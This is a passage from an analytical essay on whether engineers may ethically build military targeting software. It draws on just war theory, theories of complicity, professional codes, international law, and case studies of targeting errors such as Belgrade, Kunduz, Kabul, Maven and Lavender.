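Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept Sparrow's assumptions about just war but deny that responsibility is the crucial question, and they defend the use of autonomous weapons. For targeting software, the most useful reply comes from Sparrow's own text, because his argument requires a machine that really makes its own choices. If a weapon is merely unpredictable, he accepts that it may be close enough to long-range artillery, where the commander takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. A program that marks missile launchers in satellite images is much more like artillery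 than like a child soldier.

Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains even when humans make the final decision. His example is a fighter pilot who relies on software to tell friends from enemies and fires because a moving icon was wrong. An officer who approves a target that an algorithm has marked is in a similar position. But here engineers can reduce the problem by telling the customer how often the algorithm fails and building a log that records which version marked the target, what the officer saw and who approved it. If an engineer's employer won't let her do either, Sparrow's objection applies much more strongly to her work.

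The other version would apply even if everyone knew whom to blame. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to kill, however few errors it makes. He says the laws of war require judgement that no sorting rule can replace. For example, to decide whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, someone has to judge how much harm an act is likely to do, whether it causes that harm directly, and whether it is meant to support one side. He also argues that proportionality requires a person to consider the lives at stake before taking them.

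In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer explain why campaigners might prefer an argument about human dignity to one about mistakes. The objection that machines can't tell civilians from fighters will no longer apply once they can, but the dignity objection still will, which makes it a constraint in principle.

Critics consider dignity a weak basis for a ban. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that even if such weapons violate dignity, the violations would often be invisible. It also notes that China's written submissions to the UN's expert group included essentially all the standard objections except this one. Neither point shows that the objection is mistaken, since people can wrong someone without anybody noticing. A published response to Sparrow's later article, *Robots and Respect*, makes a stronger criticism,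 that using autonomous weapons is no less respectful than using accepted ones. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates doesn't consider each soldier as a person either. Asaro can answer that somebody still decided to shell that position, but that decision involves fairly little consideration of the soldiers as people.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether, and under what conditions, these weapons could meet a basic standard of respect. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a firmer view in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which says that law and ethics both require humans to keep control over the use of force. Anthropic drew its line in much the same place when it refused in 2026 to support autonomous weapons. But a company could refuse for reasons other than dignity. It might simply think the technology is unreliable,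 and that reason would disappear if the technology improved.

Asaro's argument permits more targeting work than its strictness suggests. He says that if a machine could distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, armies should use it to advise the soldiers. This allows detection algorithms and joined databases, provided a person really decides.

The approval workflow is where engineers are most likely to break his rule. Asaro thinks there must be a human approver who is trained, well informed, accountable for the decision and given enough time to deliberate. Someone with poor training who watches a list of targets stream past and presses a button for each may be "no better than an automaton", and Asaro considers it unethical to design a system that makes this likely. The Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days works out at about 340 a day. Whether the reviewers had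 enough time depends on how many there were, and an engineer who builds the approval screen ought to find out.

### Just war rules for engineers

Aaron Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, rejects both a total ban and the idea that weapons engineers have only ordinary business duties. Soldiers can't excuse a war crime by saying they followed orders, and he doesn't think engineers can excuse themselves by pointing to their employers. He gives them a "second order" responsibility, like that of an accessory to a crime. The Nuremberg prosecutors indicted the arms maker Gustav Krupp, a civilian, for helping to plan aggressive war, though he never stood trial because his mind was failing.

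Just war theory has one set of rules for starting wars and another for fighting them, and Fichtelberg adapts both to engineers. Engineers don't start wars, so he applies the first set to their choice of employer. An engineer should ask whether the company makes conflict more likely and whether it sells to aggressive governments. He thinks even purely defensive technology can make conflict more likely by giving leaders a sense of invincibility. On his account, an engineer should consider the customer before taking the job, whether or not helping with an unjust war would make her complicit in it.

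The second set governs what engineers build. Fichtelberg thinks some weapons, including biological, chemical and nuclear ones, are immoral in themselves because they are inherently cruel, indiscriminate or treacherous, so nobody could use them without breaking the rules. Other weapons, which he calls "morally mixed", have rare legitimate uses. Landmines are almost always wrong because they go on killing civilians for decades, but a sealed border such as the one between the two Koreas may be an exception. Most weapons fall somewhere between these and purely defensive ones. An engineer who designs a normal weapon isn't responsible if someone turns it on civilians, unless such abuse is common enough in ordinary use that she should have taken it into account.

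Fichtelberg's account covers a weapon's design, delivery and support apparatus, so it applies to targeting software. The software isn't immoral in itself, since an army can use it to pick out a tank in an empty field. But an engineer could make it immoral in itself, for example by writing a rule that marks every adult man in a district as a fighter. Most cases will be less clear, and in those his test depends on how often normal use leads to unlawful strikes. That makes part of premise 5 a question of fact, so an engineer who accepts his view can't decide about the software on principle alone.

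Engineers often can't get the information they need to apply the test. Fichtelberg concedes that there is no clear decision procedure, and that a subcontractor may not understand what a project is for. Staff at the companies that rotated through Maven may have seen only one component. An engineer also chooses an employer years before she knows which wars its customers will fight. Someone who joined Palantir in 2024 could have approved of every customer it had and still ended up supporting the Iran campaign in 2026. These problems limit how much anyone can blame her for taking the job, but she is still responsible for reconsidering it once she learns more.

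### What professional codes forbid

The main American engineering codes did not settle whether engineers may do weapons work, at least as of 2006. Fichtelberg looked at them that year and found general duties to protect the public's safety, health and welfare, but nothing about weapons.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body for computing, faced this question when it rewrote its code in 2018. Principle 1.2 requires members to avoid harm. According to Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics*, some commenters on an early draft thought this was inconsistent with military and police work, where engineers design some systems partly to cause harm. In the third draft, the task force changed the text to say that where harm is an intentional part of a system, those responsible must make sure it is ethically justified. A footnote explained that the change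 was meant to clarify that "the Code does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

The draft of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code of Ethics told engineers to minimise unintended harm but not intended harm. In *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, Becker (2018) thought that this ruined the principle. A team choosing between a hydrogen bomb and a bomb that only disabled electronics would have had no duty under it to pick the milder one. The final version fixed this by requiring engineers to minimise all harm. Becker's other main objection still applies, because the code doesn't say who decides whether harm is justified. A scientist needs permission from an outside board to experiment on people above a certain level of risk, but an engineer and her employer can decide for themselves that their reasons are good enough.

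The code's defenders could say it was never meant to work like a statute. The third draft uses "should" 76 times and "must" three times, because the task force wanted members to weigh principles that conflict. Don Gotterbarn, who worked on the update, reads it more strictly in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), saying it repeatedly tells programmers not to facilitate things that are bad for society. But this doesn't help an engineer decide whether targeting software is bad for society. Even *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a philosophical defence of the weapons industry, argues that the industry's codes sometimes need to be supplemented by more general moral reflection.

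The ACM code is stricter about how engineers behave once they have taken a job. Under its third draft, they should fully disclose a system's limitations, report signs of risk, and consider blowing the whistle if managers do nothing. An engineer who hides a detector's false alarms violates these duties, but one who builds a fast approval button and is open about its dangers may not. The ACM's harshest penalty is expulsion, and engineers don't need to be members to write software.

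### The four kinds of job

An engineer who accepts Forge's argument or absolute pacifism can rule out nearly all targeting work now. On the other views, premise 5 holds for only some jobs. None of these writers sorted jobs into the four kinds, so the table applies their principles to each kind.

| Position | Object recognition | Joining databases | Approval workflow | Checks and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
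| Forge | Forbidden | Forbidden if built for targeting | Forbidden | Allowed if they don't make new attacks possible |
| Absolute pacifism | Forbidden | Forbidden if built for targeting | Forbidden | Pacifists may disagree |
| Sparrow on responsibility | Allowed if a person decides and the limits are known | Allowed if users can trace the information | Forbidden if nobody could answer for a strike | Allowed |
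| Asaro on delegating killing | Allowed as advice | Allowed as advice | Forbidden if reviewers lack time, training or information | Allowed |
| Fichtelberg | Depends on the customer and on how often normal use is unlawful | Same test | Same test, and forbidden if the design requires unlawful strikes | Usually allowed, but the customer still matters |
| ACM code | Allowed if the harm is justified and she discloses errors | Allowed on the same terms | Allowed on the same terms | Allowed, with a duty to report failures |

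## Judging an engineer's share in other people's strikes

An engineer who accepts weapons work in general can still object to how a particular customer will use that work. Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Complicity is hardest to judge when the contribution makes the wrong less deadly.

Suppose a government with no just cause is about to bomb a foreign city so that it can annex the surrounding region, and nobody will stop it. An engineer can improve the software that selects the targets. With manual methods, the bombing would kill 1,000 civilians and 500 of the soldiers defending the city (all figures here are invented). With her software, it would kill 600 civilians and 900 soldiers, because more bombs would hit barracks and fewer would hit homes.

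### McMahan on fighting for an unjust cause

According to the traditional theory of just war, which the philosopher Michael Walzer defends, soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill as long as they follow the rules of war. Only leaders are responsible for the decision to go to war. On this view the software is a clear improvement, because it spares 400 people who may not be attacked and kills 400 more legitimate targets.

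*On the Moral Equality of Combatants* (McMahan 2006) rejects the view that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill. A person who fights back against a criminal keeps the right not to be attacked. McMahan thinks the same is true of soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion, so he considers them innocent in the sense that matters. An unjust invader who bombs only barracks therefore still kills innocent people. In the example, 1,500 innocent people die with or without the software.

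McMahan adds that attacks in an unjust war serve an aim that harms people besides those the attacks hit. The people of the annexed region would lose their independence even if the bombing killed nobody, and better software makes that loss more likely.

McMahan is writing about combatants, and an engineer doesn't fire weapons. But his point about aims applies to her too, because he finds it hard to see how any means to an unjust end could be permissible. He allows a possible exception if the same means also serves a just end that outweighs the unjust one. Suppose the software cut civilian deaths from 1,000 to 600 and left soldiers' deaths at 500. The engineer could then appeal to the 400 lives saved, though she would have to weigh them against any help the software gave to the annexation. The Open University's teaching material on McMahan explains another, much rarer exception, which is that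 attacking the defenders can be justified if they are breaking the rules of war.

McMahan spends most of the article answering defences of soldiers that engineers could also use, such as duress. He thinks a threat to a soldier's life may excuse his fighting but can't make it right, and an engineer who would lose only her salary has a much weaker excuse.

Another defence is that institutions work only if people do their jobs without second-guessing every decision. An engineer who reasons this way could cite Lonsdale's view that the public and its representatives should decide on war. McMahan partly agrees. He says a jailer shouldn't free a prisoner he believes to be innocent, because the court's procedure is more reliable than his own judgement. But McMahan doubts that an executioner may kill someone he knows to be innocent when he could help that person escape. He also points out that no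 procedure as reliable as a trial governs the decision to go to war, and that the victims are foreigners whom the institution was never meant to serve. Refusal doesn't necessarily ruin an army, either. Some Israeli soldiers refused to fight in Lebanon in 1982, and another group refused missions in the Occupied Territories twenty years later, but McMahan sees no sign that either refusal weakened Israel's ability to defend itself.

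The last defence is ignorance. McMahan thinks most soldiers in unjust wars believe their cause is just, but that this belief is seldom reasonable, because people who are about to kill strangers have to investigate first. Soldiers should be suspicious if they are fighting in a country that hasn't invaded anyone, against people whom the local civilians shelter. An engineer usually has more time to investigate than a soldier under orders, so ignorance excuses her less.

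### Bazargan on what one person can choose

McMahan's argument covers wars without a just cause, but many wars have both just and unjust aims. Bazargan argues in *The Permissibility of Aiding and Abetting Unjust Wars* (2011) that an individual may sometimes contribute to such a war even though the government does wrong by waging it.

In Bazargan's example, a government is massacring its own people. A neighbouring country could stop the massacres, but it will do so only if it can also seize an unpopulated strip of borderland that contains oil and gas. The war is unjust because the neighbour could end the killing without taking the land. Now suppose the neighbour's citizens vote in a referendum on whether to go to war. A voter can choose only a war that includes the land grab or no war at all, and Bazargan thinks she may vote for the war. The annexation is optional for her government, but she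 can't vote to stop the massacres without accepting it.

He applies the same reasoning to soldiers. If the government insists on taking the land first, a soldier may fight for the land, because the rescue won't happen otherwise. He also imagines a third country that has the advanced munitions needed to destroy the border fortifications but not enough troops to stop the massacres itself. That country may destroy them, although doing so directly serves only the annexation. Of his cases, this is the closest to a technology supplier's position.

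The engineer's situation looks similar at first. The government could call off the bombing of the city, but she can't make it do so. She can only choose between a more accurate bombing and a less accurate one.

But Bazargan's argument doesn't justify her work. He defends contributing to a "narrowly unjust" war, one that is unjust but still makes things better overall than no war would. He says he isn't defending the lesser of two evils when both wars are worse than peace, and bombing a city to annex a region is worse than peace however accurate the bombs are. He also thinks the good aim probably has to be preventing a catastrophe that the government didn't cause. Here, the engineer's own customer would cause the extra civilian deaths she would prevent. Without some limit like this, a government could recruit reluctant engineers by threatening to bomb carelessly.

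An engineer might keep Bazargan's central idea, that what the victims would prefer carries some weight, and drop his limits. The people in his example would rather lose the borderland than go on being massacred. The residents of the bombed city might prefer accurate bombs if they had to be bombed. But they might also prefer an inaccurate bombing that failed to win the war, and the 400 additional soldiers have no reason to prefer her software. Her case is much better if the software reduces civilian deaths without killing more soldiers or helping the annexation. Even then, she would help kill some people whom a stray bomb would have missed.

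If the war has a serious just aim, Bazargan's argument does apply. Suppose the government's bombing would also stop an army unit that is massacring a minority in the city, and the government won't stop the unit without also annexing the region. The engineer may then be allowed to help. If she can restrict her software to targets connected with the massacres, she should, since Bazargan considers it morally better to contribute only to the just aim than to both. He notes that civilians usually have more choice than soldiers about which aims they promote.

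In *Unjust Wars Worth Fighting For*, the legal philosopher Victor Tadros reaches a similar conclusion by examining the 2003 Iraq war. He argues that a war can be unjust for several reasons, including its cause, its casualties and its use of resources that could have helped people elsewhere, and that these reasons only sometimes make it wrong to take part.

Bazargan, who now writes as Bazargan-Forward, has since given a reason for withholding support even from a just war. In *War Ethics and Why We Shouldn't Hope for the Best in Iran* (Blog of the APA, 2026), he argues that the successful American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January encouraged the administration to attack Iran in February. If so, supporters of the raid have reason to regret it even if it was just. An engineer whose software helps a government win easily should therefore consider what that government will attempt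 next. Bazargan-Forward admits that such predictions can be wrong, since a government that fails in one war may look for an easier victory elsewhere.

### Horton's conditional duty

Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) gives a reason to think that others can fairly criticise an engineer for not doing more good in a job, even if she was free to turn it down and sees any good she does in it as a bonus.

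Horton imagines two children in mortal danger. You can do nothing, lose both your arms saving one child, or lose both your arms saving both children. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great, but saving only one child seems wrong because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. Together, these judgements seem to imply that someone who won't save both should save neither, which is hard to believe because a child who would have been saved would then die.

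Horton's solution depends on what you are willing to give up. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can't cite that loss as a reason not to save both children. Horton writes that "because you are willing to save one, you ought to save both". If you still won't save both, you ought to save one.

In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Pummer (2019) raises two difficulties with Horton's solution. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires, because their willingness to make it creates the duty. It also seems to treat generous people more harshly, because if two people both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to lose them has done wrong. Pummer prefers to say that someone who won't save both children is permitted, but not required, to save one. He still finds it plausible that saving only one is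 wrong when saving both requires no greater sacrifice, which is the judgement an engineer needs.

Suppose the engineer is designing a target approval screen, in a job she was free to refuse, and can show the date of each satellite image with no extra work. If the date helps reviewers notice that a building has changed use, leaving it out would be wrong. Her freedom to refuse the job doesn't excuse a worse design. But if her employer would fire her for showing the date, the safer design requires a greater sacrifice from her than the other one, and Horton's argument is no longer enough to settle what she must do.

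The comparison with the children is also limited, because any help is better than none in Horton's case, but a badly built targeting program may be worse than no program. Pummer's example fits better. You may say something nice or say nothing, but if you aren't going to say something nice, you should say nothing. Similarly, if the engineer's manager won't allow image dates and the screen would cause more deaths without them, she should stop working on it rather than build the inferior version. To know whether it would cause more deaths, she also has to ask what her replacement would build.

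In another of Pummer's examples, a person who is going to commit murder ought to do it gently rather than brutally, but even a gentle murder is impermissible. If McMahan is right about the bombed city, the engineer's work is forbidden too. She ought to leave, and for as long as she stays she ought to make the software as harmless as she can. She can't justify staying by counting the lives she saves by working carefully rather than carelessly, because she has to compare staying with leaving.

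### Grading two jobs

Engineers who contribute to the same bombing can differ greatly in how much blame they deserve. Chiara Lepora, who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a way to grade this in their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*. In a précis with the same title, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. They treat a person who cooperates in the wrong as a co-principal, who bears full responsibility along with the others.

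The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness refers to the wrong itself, here the bombing. Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acts voluntarily, knows (or should know) that she is contributing, and knows that what she contributes to is wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, she bears no responsibility and therefore no blame.

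A contribution to a wrong is essential if the wrong would have depended on it in every similar situation, and potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in only some. It also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of causes or if the contributor helped make the plan, and it matters whether she can reverse it. Shared purpose is the extent to which her aims overlap with the wrongdoer's.

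In an invented example, one engineer writes a tool that removes duplicate records and corrects addresses. Her company sells it to hundreds of customers, including hospitals, retailers and the air force that is bombing the city. Another engineer builds a model that ranks the air force's possible targets. The scores below, also invented, run from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Data-cleaning tool | Target-ranking model |
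|---|---|---|
| Badness of the bombing | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Contribution | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Shared purpose | 0 | 0 |
| Blame | 0.03 | 0.54 |

The first engineer works voluntarily but has little idea that the air force uses her tool. The air force could easily buy another one, and many other people make decisions between her writing the code and a bomb being dropped. The second engineer knows what her model is for, and it affects which buildings the air force attacks first. The bombing would go ahead without her, so her contribution to it isn't 1. But it might be 1 for a particular family if they die in a building that nobody would have chosen without the model.

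These scores can change while the engineer does the same job. Suppose the air force's targeting staff ask the first engineer to help them merge lists of coordinates, and she agrees. She now knows where her work is going, so her responsibility might rise to 0.9 and her contribution to 0.2. Her blame would then be 0.18, six times what it was.

The second engineer may not belong on this scale. In the summary, a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm is a contributor, but consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime are co-principals in the regime's tracking of innocent people. An engineer who tunes a ranking model for this particular city looks more like the consultants.

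Oddly, shared purpose in the formula doesn't depend on how much someone contributes or how bad the wrong is. If the first engineer knew no more than she did originally but fully supported the annexation, her score would rise from 0.03 to 0.33, almost entirely because of her attitude. That may be a fair judgement of her character, but it is little help in deciding whether she should stop maintaining the tool.

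The formula also leaves out the lives that a contribution saves, which Lepora and Goodin consider separately. They accept that contributing to a wrong can be the lesser evil, for example when supplying a warlord is the only way to keep other people from starving. But they think it is better to admit the wrong than to deny it "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure". Hannah Arendt distrusted arguments from the lesser evil for a related reason. She thought that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil.

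Their earlier article *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) is about aid organisations working in camps after the 1994 genocide. Perpetrators ran the camps and used the refugees as human shields. The case is an imperfect precedent for staying to reduce harm, because aid workers give food to people in need, even if some of the benefit goes to those who control the camp. The engineer gives a tool to the attacker, and any benefit to the city's residents depends on how the attacker uses it.

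### Legal liability for aiding a war crime

McMahan thinks it is wrong to help bomb the barracks in an unjust war, but he acknowledges that international law doesn't punish people merely for taking part in such a war. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes aggression a crime only for people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military actions. An engineer's legal risk therefore comes mainly from helping with specific war crimes, such as deliberate attacks on civilians.

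Courts disagree about the state of mind required for aiding a crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person aids a crime if her help has a substantial effect on it and she knows that the help assists the crime, even if she doesn't want the crime to happen. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute instead covers someone who helps "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Read strictly, this means she must want the crime to succeed, but a looser reading requires only that she deliberately gives help while knowing what it will be used for. Article 25(3)(d) also covers people who knowingly contribute to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose, so a defendant can't always avoid liability by showing that she disapproved of the crime.

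Suppose the air force starts using the ranking model to bomb homes deliberately, and the engineer finds out but stays because she hopes to reduce the deaths. She could be liable under the knowledge test if her model has a substantial effect on the attacks. She probably isn't liable under the strict purpose test. The engineer with the data-cleaning tool isn't liable under either test as long as she doesn't know about the attacks.

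In Sweden, Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, former executives of Lundin Oil, are accused of complicity in war crimes during Sudan's second civil war, and the case depends partly on what they knew. According to Africanews' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026), prosecutors say the two men asked Sudan's government to make its military responsible for security at an exploration site, and that this led to aerial bombing, the killing of civilians and the burning of villages. The indictment alleges that they knew the army would have to seize the area by force, ThePrint reports. Lundin says the accusations are false. Stockholms tingsrätt, the court hearing the case, has postponed its verdict from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 (*Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026).

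In the United States, victims have lost one way to sue technology companies. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement claimed that Cisco had built surveillance technology that let China identify and arrest them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that courts can't create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, which foreigners have used to bring human rights claims. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the Court also held that the US torture victim law doesn't allow claims for aiding and abetting. The ruling concerns civil lawsuits, so it doesn't protect an engineer from criminal prosecution.

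## Comparing the software's mistakes with those of manual methods

Even if an engineer finds no objection to the work in principle or in law, the case for doing it still depends on premise 2, that targeting software reduces mistakes per strike. The ideal test would compare the error rates of manual methods and the software on the same targets. The public record instead contains detailed investigations of a few manual failures and scattered accuracy figures for the software. The investigations show where each error began, and therefore what kind of program could have caught it.

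### Three manual failures

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. The CIA's director gave Congress the CIA's account of the error in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999).

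The CIA had the street address of the agency it meant to target but needed coordinates. None of the three maps it used showed the building, so an officer estimated the position with a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate location, and picked out the embassy by mistake. CIA staff reviewed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found it.

Two later checks also failed. Staff searched for protected sites near the coordinates, but every database that listed the embassy still had it at its old address, about four miles away. Military reviewers then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with an entry a mapping analyst had put into the database, a process Tenet called circular. Another intelligence officer, who heard about the target by chance, remembered that the supply agency was a block away from the coordinates. He phoned the task force in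 Naples three days before the strike and again on the day of the strike, when the aircraft was already on its way.

A program that joined the official databases would have missed this error, because they all contained it. A wider search might have found it, since a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address and some maps showed the embassy in the right place. A simpler remedy would have been a field in the target record showing how the coordinates were obtained. Tenet considered this a critical lesson of the bombing, and thought reviewers needed to know how confident the CIA was in the location. Software could also have let the officer who doubted the target attach his concern to its record, where everyone handling the target would have seen it.

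On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. CENTCOM, the US command for the region, investigated, and its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* reports at least 30 deaths, a toll MSF later raised to 42. MSF had supplied the correct coordinates, and military staff had entered them on the no-strike list, but the aircrew had no ready access to the list and their satellite radio had failed on the way.

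The crew were looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres from the hospital. They had moved several miles away after someone fired a missile at them, and from there the target's coordinates led their system to an open field. They searched by eye instead and chose a building that matched the description. Texas Public Radio (2016) reports that one crew member warned it might be the wrong one. MSF began calling American officials 11 minutes after the first shots, and the commander on the ground stopped the attack 19 minutes later.

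A program on the aircraft that compared its aim point with the no-strike list would very probably have caught this mistake, without any AI. According to CENTCOM (2016), the military adopted a similar remedy and now loads the list into aircraft systems before take-off, so crews rely less on radio. Kunduz is the best evidence that engineers can save lives by building checks and warnings.

An error like the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 is much harder to prevent with software. Roque reports in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that a strike team in Qatar wrongly identified an aid worker, Zamarai Ahmadi, as a threat to the American evacuation and followed his car. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that the team had misinterpreted its intelligence. The Intercept (2021) notes that in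 his summary he blamed communication breakdowns and confirmation bias (reading new information as support for an existing belief) during eight hours of surveillance.

No register would have flagged a private car. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) reports that Said's review did find evidence the strike team had missed that children were at the site two minutes before the launch. Video software that detects people might have caught this. But the underlying mistake was to misread what Ahmadi was doing, and a program that logged every stop he made could have given the team more to misread.

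### The casualty files

The New York Times's civilian casualty files suggest that errors like these were fairly common. In December 2021 the reporter Azmat Khan published an analysis of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Confirmation bias came up repeatedly, as did surveillance footage too brief or too poor to show who was in a building. Algorithms could help with some of this by searching recorded footage that nobody has time to watch, but they can't make up for footage that was never recorded.

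In its documents, the military blamed misidentification in only 4 per cent of cases. At the casualty sites that Khan and colleagues visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Khan later analysed the military's investigation of the Kabul strike. According to Common Dreams, that analysis showed that officials knew the strike had probably killed civilians, including children, but lied about it.

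The official error rate for manual methods is therefore probably too low, which would make any software look worse by comparison than it should. But the same military also counts the software's mistakes, and it may miss those for the same reasons.

### Maven's accuracy figures

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024 Bloomberg published figures from the 18th Airborne Corps, whose analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks 84 per cent of the time. Maven's figure was about 60 per cent, and less than 30 per cent in bad conditions such as snow.

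Figures published in 2026 mostly describe Maven's earlier years too. In the podcast by Klonick and colleagues, Steve Feldstein says that models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in desert-like places such as Afghanistan but less than 30 per cent of the time in the dense forests of the Philippines. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven gives a similar figure for the first generation of models in unfamiliar terrain, with accuracy sometimes below 10 per cent.

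Such falls can happen because a model learns the background instead of the object. French, in *War and Technology*, describes an experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed some of the results to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and 10 of them trusted the classifier. A launcher detector trained only on desert footage could have the same flaw, and good results in the desert wouldn't reveal it.

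The old percentages are not a reliable guide to how Maven performs now, because computer vision has improved a lot since the first models and engineers retrain the algorithms for new places. An engineer at one of the suppliers can ask for current results, broken down by terrain and weather, and she should be suspicious if nobody can produce them.

She should also ask what "correct" means. An algorithm that misses 40 out of 100 tanks but never marks a tractor as a tank performs poorly, but it puts no civilian at risk of a mistaken strike. Another might find 95 of the tanks but also mark 30 tractors as tanks. A single accuracy figure may not show which of these algorithms the military has bought.

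### Why recognising an object doesn't settle the matter

French recounts an episode in Somalia in 1992, when a US Marine colonel, Michael Campbell, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor neighbourhood. The turrets turned towards his unit, and his subordinates begged him to fire. Campbell hesitated because something about the movement seemed wrong. Then the hatches opened and children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks overnight, and the children had been playing in them.

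An object recognition program would have correctly marked three tanks, but it would not have shown who was inside. French thinks such a system would have put Campbell under even more pressure to fire.

Tanks are military objects whoever is sitting in them, but the status of most buildings and vehicles depends on their use, which an image often doesn't show. The same truck can carry missile parts or flour. So 99 per cent accuracy in detecting vehicles wouldn't show that 99 per cent of the vehicles marked were lawful targets.

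*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an early use of Maven in the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the strike was still a mistake. Without the detection, the men might have driven past unnoticed.

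### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The monitoring group Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes there since 2007, and Maven arrived in December 2017. Roughly one in seven alleged strikes reportedly killed or injured civilians in the two years before Maven arrived, rising to more than one in five in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny. Maven's algorithms were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar terrain is a poor explanation for the increase.

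But the rules changed at about the same time. The Trump administration loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain the whole increase. The figures also combine mistaken strikes with incidental civilian harm, and the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI.

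Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. That is fair, but it does not show that Maven increased harm. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but a supplier that wants credit for reducing mistakes should have figures to support the claim.

### When most people aren't fighters

Some targeting software marks people instead of objects, and this creates a problem even for an accurate test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a territory has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. A program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 5 per cent of everyone else.

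| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone else | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 people the program marks, 9,000 are fighters, or about 15 per cent. The other 85 per cent are not, even though the program correctly leaves 95 per cent of non-fighters unmarked. This happens because non-fighters outnumber fighters 99 to 1.

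A second, independent test helps a great deal. If analysts applied one with the same error rates to everyone marked, 8,100 fighters and 2,475 others would remain, making the list about 77 per cent fighters. But a second test that relied on the same phone records as the first might repeat its errors and remove hardly anyone.

The best-known account of such a system is +972 Magazine's April 2024 investigation of Lavender, a program Israel used in its war in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a sample by hand and found that about 10 per cent of those marked had little or no connection to a militant group. Officers nevertheless spent only about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male.

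That 10 per cent is the share of the list that was wrong. The comparable figure in the invented example is 85 per cent, not 5 per cent. For only 10 per cent of the list to be wrong in the invented territory, a program that still caught 9,000 fighters could flag no more than about 0.1 per cent of everyone else, or 1,000 people. Lavender's reported error rate would therefore be impressive for a program, but if it held across the whole list, it would still mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked for death.

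The 20-second review is a worse problem. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while spending an hour on each would take roughly 18 working years. Checking that the target is male would catch almost none of the likely errors, which +972's sources said included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

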